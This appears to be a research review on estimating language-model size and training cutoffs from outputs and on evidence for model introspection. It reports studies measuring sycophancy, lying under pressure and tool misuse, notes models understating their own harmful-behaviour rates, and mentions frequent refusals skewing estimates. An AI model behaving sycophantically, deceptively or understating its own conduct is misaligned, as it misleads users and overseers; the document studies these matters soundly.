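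A wrong name can be firm evidence about the dates of a model's training data. One of Anthropic's models, asked in Russian and without a system prompt, called itself DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released that model in December 2024, so however the name got into the Anthropic model's training text, that text almost certainly includes material from about then or later.

Better evidence of a model's origin usually comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic based its accusation on account activity. A developer who looked at the published files for Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, noticed that two blocks of parameters had the same role as in Meta's LLaMA but different names. That was evidence that 01.AI had reused LLaMA's architecture without credit, but not that it had copied LLaMA's parameters.

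## Could a model's size be worked out from what it knows?

A model's size can be roughly estimated from its answers on other subjects, though its statements about its own size are poor evidence. Storing facts takes capacity, so a larger model can store more of them. If a developer halved a model's parameter count and trained it on the same text, its score on a hard quiz would probably fall, but the size it gives when asked might stay the same. Researchers have used such scores to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret.

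### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a parameter can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each person's details at random and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. Random details have an exact information content, because a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person's details take

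16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 ≈ 46.6 bits.

With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold

7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits,

or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of about 300 million invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

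Training conditions vary in practice, and they affect how much a model stores per parameter. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances they stored 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Nobody outside the developer knows these conditions for a closed model, so an examiner can't work out its size simply by measuring its knowledge in bits and dividing by two.

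A quiz also samples only a tiny part of what a model knows. Knowing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, so answering 1,400 such questions takes about 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. To estimate a size in the billions, an examiner has to compare the model's score with the scores of models whose sizes are public.

The comparison is reasonable because size also predicts recall in ordinary models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models from four families, size and the amount of published work on the topic explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single families they explained 74–94%, which suggests that differences in developers' data and training account for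 part of the rest.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate a model's size from 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. (This Li is not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The questions range from the capital of Norway in the first tier, to the year Hunan Normal University was founded (1938) in the third, to the body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into (the Soyana) in the seventh. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work.

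A question's tier depends on which of six reference models answer it correctly. The models range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, the third tier includes questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gets wrong but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answers correctly. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

The estimate then takes three steps:

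1. Put the questions to the model and have another model mark the answers. Average the marks within each tier, then average the seven tiers to get the accuracy.
2. Do the same for open models of known size and fit a straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of size. The first version used 89 models and the current one uses 93.
3. Read the unknown model's size off the line.

In the current version, the line is

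accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(size in billions) + 0.242,

so a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra answered all the questions in the first two tiers, 97%, 91%, 70% and 25% in the next four, and 7% in the last. Its average is 70.1%, which gives

log₁₀(size) = (0.701 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 2.887,

and 10^2.887 is about 771. The estimate is 771 billion parameters, and the true figure is 550 billion.

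Because the scale is logarithmic, a gain of five points in accuracy doubles the estimate. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. These figures exclude models that refused unusually often or that post-training had damaged, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

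| Model | Accuracy | Predicted size | Actual size | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 642 billion | 671 billion | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 106 billion | 117 billion | 0.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70.1% | 771 billion | 550 billion | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 358 billion | 3.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 28.4% | 1.8 billion | 362 million | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 146 million | 596 million | 0.2 |
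| Hermes 3 405B | 45.6% | 22 billion | 405 billion | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 77.3% | 2.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 60.1% | 181 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.1 |

The last two rows are the same model, and switching off its reasoning cut the estimate by a factor of twelve. SmolLM2-360M, by contrast, scored too high for its size. It got 18% on the hardest tier, slightly more than GPT-5. That score can't reflect real knowledge in such a small model, and Li acknowledges that part of the accuracy on that tier comes from lucky or partly informed guesses.

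Ordinary exams would be less useful for estimating a model's size. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores for models of a given size have risen by about two points a month as training methods have improved. Li found that scores on the obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models can therefore serve as references for newer ones.

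In mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. The test can't reveal much about the rest of the architecture. If models of any depth store about 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, a deep model and a shallow one of the same size should get similar scores.

### Estimates for closed models

The current version gives these sizes for models whose developers have not published them. The ranges are meant to contain the true size nine times out of ten.

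| Model | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok-3 | 2.1 trillion | 0.6–6.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

The highest estimates are even less certain than the ranges suggest, because very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, which leaves little data for fitting the line at that size.

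The one outside check on these estimates is a statement Elon Musk made to investors, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts both earlier models at 3 trillion, about 50% above the estimates. Both estimates' ranges include that figure, but they also include everything from 0.7 to 6 trillion.

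Claude Opus 4.8's low estimate probably reflects caution rather than size. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses more questions looks smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The formula converts these scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier model refused 15%. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

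### The faults in the first version

The first version, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside reviewers, whom Li thanks in the current version, repeated the analysis and found serious faults in the scoring and the questions.

In that version, each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often, and it flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same gain in accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size, which inflated the estimates for the best models.

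The reviewers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places share a name. Correcting both faults gave an estimate for GPT-5.5 of about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The reviewers took the change as a sign that the estimates depend too heavily on details of the method, though they thought the core idea was sound. They did not present the new figure as the model's true size.

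Li responded by removing the penalty for wrong answers, which makes negative scores impossible, and dropping 89 questions. The current paper also shows what the old scoring rules would give:

| Version | Scoring | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First version | One-point penalty, negative scores raised to zero | 9.7 trillion |
| Reviewers' correction | One-point penalty, negative scores kept | 1.5 trillion |
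| Current version | No penalty | 4.7 trillion |
| Current version, old rule as coded | One-point penalty, negative scores raised to zero | 4.9 trillion |
| Current version, old rule as described | One-point penalty, negative scores kept | 1.5 trillion |

The rule that produced 9.7 trillion gives about half that in the current version, after changes to the questions and the reference models. Removing the penalty leaves nothing to tune, but it favours models that guess over models that refuse. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion against 538 billion). With a one-point penalty and negative scores raised to zero, both come out at 1.2 trillion. The fit to the open models is about equally good either way, so it doesn't show which closed model is larger.

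### Size from famous texts

Memory can also be measured without a quiz. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) had models guess the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Practically every developer's training data contains these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. The fragments were 4 to 24 words long, and each model received 123,000 prompts, including some from obscure texts for comparison. Marking needs no judgement, because each guess is either right or wrong.

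Nikolić calculates a safe minimum for a model's size, rather than a best estimate, in two ways. The first combines all of the model's results into a single index and predicts its size from a curve fitted to 19 open dense models, which use every parameter for every token. When Nikolić left out each of these models in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so the minimum is half the predicted size. The second takes the size of the largest dense model that the model being tested consistently beats across the texts. Nikolić uses the higher of the two minimums.

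Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters. The curve gives an estimate of 667 billion, with a minimum of 334 billion. Because the model also beat one with 405 billion parameters, the final minimum is 405 billion.

The minimum was below the true size for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the test, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, yet the curve gave an estimate of 302 billion for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion. Its minimum was valid only because the curve's estimate was halved. The head-to-head comparisons are also wrong about one time in ten when they indicate that a model is larger, so the minimums are not guaranteed.

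The two approaches disagree about closed models:

| Model | Estimate by Li | Minimum by Nikolić |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

A minimum from the famous texts can be lower than the quiz estimate without contradicting it, but the two methods also rank models differently. GPT-4.1 looks larger than Claude Opus 4.6 in the quiz, while the famous-text curve gives minimums of 122 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 4, the minimum is eight times the quiz estimate and far above its range. Refusals are the likely reason, since a model that declines to describe an obscure researcher may still complete a line from *Hamlet*.

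The same contrast appears with Hermes 3 405B, a fine-tuned Llama model whose size is public. The quiz-based estimate was 22 billion parameters, but the estimate based on the famous texts was within a factor of two of the true 405 billion.

### Recoverable and available information

Information about a model is recoverable if some procedure can extract it from the model's outputs or internal state, but it is available to the model only if the model can use it to answer questions. For example, the approximate end of OLMo 2's training data is recoverable from the verb tenses the model uses, but the year in its answers seems to come from elsewhere. A model's size is also recoverable, at least roughly, but that alone is no reason to expect it to be available to the model.

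Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a fact a model learns to use in one task often fails to appear in others during training. Different sets of parameters seemed to support different tasks involving the same fact. A model's own size is harder for it to work out than such a fact is to recall, because size shows only in the pattern of the model's successes and failures across many questions.

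The methods of Li and Nikolić need many scored answers, an answer key and reference models of known size to recover that pattern. A model that simply answers "How many parameters do you have?" has none of these in its context.

One answer would reveal very little about a model's size, even if the model could verify that the answer was right. Llama 3.1 70B got 57% of the fourth-tier questions right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 26%. If an unknown model is equally likely to be either one, a correct answer to one of these questions raises the probability that it is the 70B model from 50% to only 69%.

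A model also can't mark its own answers without an answer key, because it can't tell a confident mistake from a fact. Its impression of how much it knows would be a poor substitute. In the FinDendro test, the small Qwen3-8B claimed more knowledge than GPT-5 did, so size estimates based on those claims would have ranked it as the larger model.

The reference models are the easiest part to supply. A model's training data, if recent enough, may include the published scores and sizes of other models, and perhaps the formula. It would not include the model's own score, because nobody could run the test before the model existed.

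A model could estimate its size if its prompt included its score. Given an accuracy of 56.4% and the formula, gpt-oss-120b could calculate an estimate of 106 billion parameters. An agent with internet access could also measure its own accuracy by sending the questions to another copy of itself and checking the answers against reference works. In both cases, the model would be estimating its size from test results, as an outside examiner would.

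Neither Li nor Nikolić reports testing whether a model can estimate its size from its own scores. A simple test would leave the model's name out of the prompt and sometimes swap in another model's scores. If gpt-oss-120b answered about 106 billion parameters with its own scores and about 16 billion with gpt-oss-20b's, it would be using the scores to estimate size. If its answer stayed near 117 billion with either set, the answer would have to come from something else, such as a figure its developer had added in training.

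## Do models have any access to themselves that outsiders lack?

A model that infers its size from its test scores has no advantage over an outsider with the same scores. To show privileged access, it would have to describe itself better than another model can from the same evidence. Researchers have made this comparison for behaviour, the temperature setting and changes to a network's internal state. None of the studies below made it for size or training cutoffs, so their relevance to those depends on how well the results generalize.

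### The dispute over temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the more likely one is about 55 times as probable as the other at T = 0.5, but only about 4 times as probable at T = 1.5. The software applies T after the network has computed the scores, so the setting affects the network only through the tokens the software draws, which the network reads when it continues the text.

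Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Their first example fails this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and, when describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It can't read aloud, and they think it was imitating accounts by human writers.

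Comșa and Shanahan's second example is temperature. When they asked the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". They count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They chose these examples to illustrate the idea and did not measure how often the model was right.

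Song and colleagues tested the same request on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which produced 567 sentences per model. The answers depended largely on the requested style, and three of the four models also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

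In a second experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. All four models judged every sentence, knowing the request that had produced it. Accuracy was at chance both for a model's own sentences and for other models'. Since none of the models could tell the temperature from these sentences, the experiment provides little evidence about how well they infer it from more revealing text. But a model with privileged access would not have needed the text, so the result is good evidence against such access.

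The two sides largely agree on how the model reaches its answer. Comșa and Shanahan never claimed privileged access, and they draw on theories in which people know their own minds by much the same means as they know other people's. They suggest that a model could report other "functional or structural parameters" in a similar way. By their definition, a model would be introspecting if it estimated its size by answering hard questions and marking the answers, but an outsider could estimate the model's size by the same method.

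*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for language. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched the probabilities they gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Predicting one's own next answer

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about answers they had not yet given, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The comparison had three steps:

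1. Fine-tune a model on 30,000 questions of this kind, using its own actual behaviour as the correct answers.
2. Fine-tune a different model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model.
3. Ask both to predict the first model's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither saw in this training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A difference in general ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

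Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of the old model, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

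Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer, then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story it would write, since it can't produce a long output in one step. The model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared for some short answers. Llama correctly predicted whether it would abandon an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

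The outsider in this experiment had records of the model but not the model itself. Anyone able to run Llama could give it the prompt and look at the second character, which would take about as much computation as asking it for a prediction. The strict definition from Song and colleagues allows an outsider any method that takes equal or less computation, so it is debatable whether the result qualifies. They nevertheless cite it as evidence of privileged access.

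### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

People usually want to know how a model tends to behave rather than details such as the second character of its next reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested these tendencies with nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They used six small and medium-sized models, plus three frontier models that they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

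Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each one. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The model predicted its rate for every condition, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero. They chose the prompts using one part of the data and scored them on another.

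A model could do well here just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To find out how much of the behaviour was specific to each model, Blandfort and Pawar correlated its rates with the average rates of the other models. If r is that correlation and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is

1 − (r/c)².

If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, to take hypothetical values, the share would be about 56%. The measured shares ranged from about 4%, for the test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, to about 97%, for tests of whether an agent follows a policy. So on some evaluations, there was a lot a model could know about itself.

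The table gives the average correlations.

| Evidence in the prompt | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

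More evidence made the predictions more accurate, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.35 is a slightly unfair comparison because it averages several models' answers, which removes noise. The question about AI agents in general gives a fairer comparison because the same model answers it alone. The most accurate prediction (0.53) came from averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking any model anything.

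Claude Sonnet 4 might be better at reading records than the models it was compared with. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The predictions correlated at 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others', so the models gained no advantage from having produced the behaviour themselves.

A model asked about AI agents in general may also be answering for itself. If so, its answers should fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. On the final test data, Blandfort and Pawar found that this difference was only 0.02 even when models were asked about themselves, and similar when they were asked about AI agents in general. Earlier data had shown a larger effect on exam questions. When a model was given the questions and predicted another model's score, its predictions fitted its own performance (0.28)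 better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model working on it, and any difficulty it has then affects the prediction. That would be a kind of inside information, but the advantage on exam questions almost vanished in the final test.

The best evidence for some self-knowledge comes from Blandfort and Pawar. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own behaviour still correlated with that behaviour at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average explained. Part of this correlation could come from a model reading the questions well in a way the others did not, rather than from self-knowledge. When models saw only a description, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

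Naming the model did change the rates it predicted. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. When asked "would you", they often stated a policy ("I would not") and answered exactly zero, whereas they estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

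The frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the frontier models' self-reports could still be modestly better.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured behaviour. From sample questions of one type, each model learned to estimate how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". All four became better at predicting their own bias towards saying yes on new types of question. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

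The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe. Llama's bias moved by 27 percentage points on average, and Gemma 4 31B's by only 5. A tuned model can therefore end up partly describing its old behaviour, so Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour again after training.

The gains on other evaluations need a further correction. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41, but the correlation for the other models' average also rose by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma behave more like them. The gain specific to Gemma was therefore 0.29. The corresponding gain for Llama was 0.09. The tests of sycophancy and exam performance showed no consistent gain across the models.

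Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, and tested whether it improved self-reports about general behaviour.

| Model | Correct about its next answer, before → after | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
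| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

They suggest, as an interpretation, that a model's next answer forms in its internal state as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that state to a report. But a rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any single run of the network, so on this account training can only make the model memorise it.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result on nine other tasks. In one, a short misleading statement added to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten tries and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did.

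Zeng and colleagues rewarded three small open models for accurately predicting their own behaviour, which improved their overall scores. The researchers then had models predict each other. A Qwen model predicted how likely an edit was to change Llama's answer better than Llama did. But Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, so the comparison doesn't rule out privileged access. It does show that an outsider's greater capability can outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself.

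### Noticing a change in the internal state

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models can detect a change to their internal state that doesn't appear in the conversation. In half of the trials, he added a pattern of numbers representing a concept, such as bread, to the network's internal state. In every trial, he asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". The prompt was the same with or without the injection, so someone who read only the prompt could do no better than guess. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

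Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. With the settings they used for most tests, the model detected about 39% of the injections and never reported one that had not happened. They traced the effect through two groups of features, which are patterns of activity in the network:

- "Gate" features in later layers normally push the model towards answering "no".
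- "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to the injected pattern and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell to about 10%. This is better evidence than a correct answer alone because it connects the altered state to the report step by step.

The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42% of the trials without one, about as often as in the trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it only imitated good ones. Macar and colleagues also found that default behaviour hides part of the ability. Removing the direction in the internal state that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection of weaker injections from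 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ask what the model detects. They added trials that left the model's internal state alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called these trials injections. With a third choice for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no interference. Gemma 3 27B largely succeeded with two choices but failed with three.

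The two sets of results are compatible, because Gemma's gates and evidence carriers could detect that something is unusual without identifying where it came from. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could do this, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever numbers in the internal state grow too large. The model would still have information that a reader of the conversation lacks, but it would not be examining its own workings in any richer sense.

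They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers built labels that did not follow the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

### Confidence as an internal signal

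Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports. Models played a game in which they could answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to get as many right as possible as a team. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong to its teammate.

Many of the models did this to some extent, and more recent ones did it better. Once Ackerman removed the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, a model's decisions to answer had a correlation of at most 0.3 with whether it had earlier got the questions right. The correlation with the model's own uncertainty, measured from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, was higher, at up to nearly 0.5. The model can't use those final probabilities while it is deciding, but an earlier stage of its calculation may carry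 similar information.

### Passing states and fixed facts

The positive results all concern things that vary from one run of a network to the next, unlike a model's size and cutoff, which stay the same in every conversation. A model's next answer, its confidence in a fact and an injected concept each leave a trace in the network's internal state that later layers can use.

| Quantity | Does it vary between runs of one model? | Trace available while the model answers |
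|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Only the text already written |
| Property of the next answer | Yes | The internal state that leads to the answer |
| Injected concept | Yes | The altered internal state |
| Confidence in one fact | Yes | Probably a signal in the internal state |
| Rate of a behaviour over many situations | No | None in any single run, on the view of Blandfort and Pawar |
| Training cutoff | No | Indirect signs, such as confidence in dated facts |
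| Number of layers or parameters | No | None known |

Detecting an injection depends on a contrast with the network's normal state. The number of layers in gpt-oss-120b offers no such contrast, because it has always been 36. Rewarding the answer "36 layers" in training would not require the model to introspect either, because it could memorise the number, as it would its maker's name. Binder and colleagues similarly consider GPT-4o's true statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" unlikely to be introspective, because the fact was probably in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

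A network could in principle count its own layers. Each layer could add 1 to a running total in the internal state, and the last could turn the total into a word. Ordinary training doesn't favour such a counter, because in a 36-layer network memorising "36" works just as well. Researchers could test which method a network uses by making it skip four layers and asking again. A network that counts would then answer 32, while one that had memorised the number would still answer 36.

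A model would find it harder to detect how many parameters it has. gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses only about 4% of its parameters to process any one token, so the rest could not contribute to a count made during that step.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, draw on John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. The machine has two parts, a working mechanism and a tape that describes it. A language model's parameters are part of its working mechanism, but running on them doesn't give the model a description of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model would need an adequate description of its own parameters to redesign itself completely, and they find no evidence that current models have one. Their argument doesn't rule out a model knowing its parameter count, which requires far less information.

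The training cutoff is a more promising case, because it affects which facts a model is confident about. Binder and colleagues speculate that models might learn about their circumstances by introspecting on the scope of their knowledge. Even a weak signal could be enough if the model combined it over many facts. In Ackerman's tests, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. Suppose the figure is 70%, and that a model gets every question from before its cutoff right and every later one wrong. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread on both sides, comparing the average confidence for n questions from each side identifies the earlier period with probability

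Φ(0.524 × √n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One question from each side gives 70%, and ten from each side give 95%. Real questions would be less tidy, since models miss many facts from before their cutoff.

The signals are hard to combine because each one arises when the model considers a particular fact, and a question about the cutoff mentions none. A reasoning model could go through a list of events before answering, but so could an outsider. To have privileged access, the model would have to do the comparison internally, with less work than the outsider's test takes. Blandfort and Pawar tested something similar by giving models only a description of a situation and asking for a rate of behaviour. The answers correlated with the true rates at 0.04.
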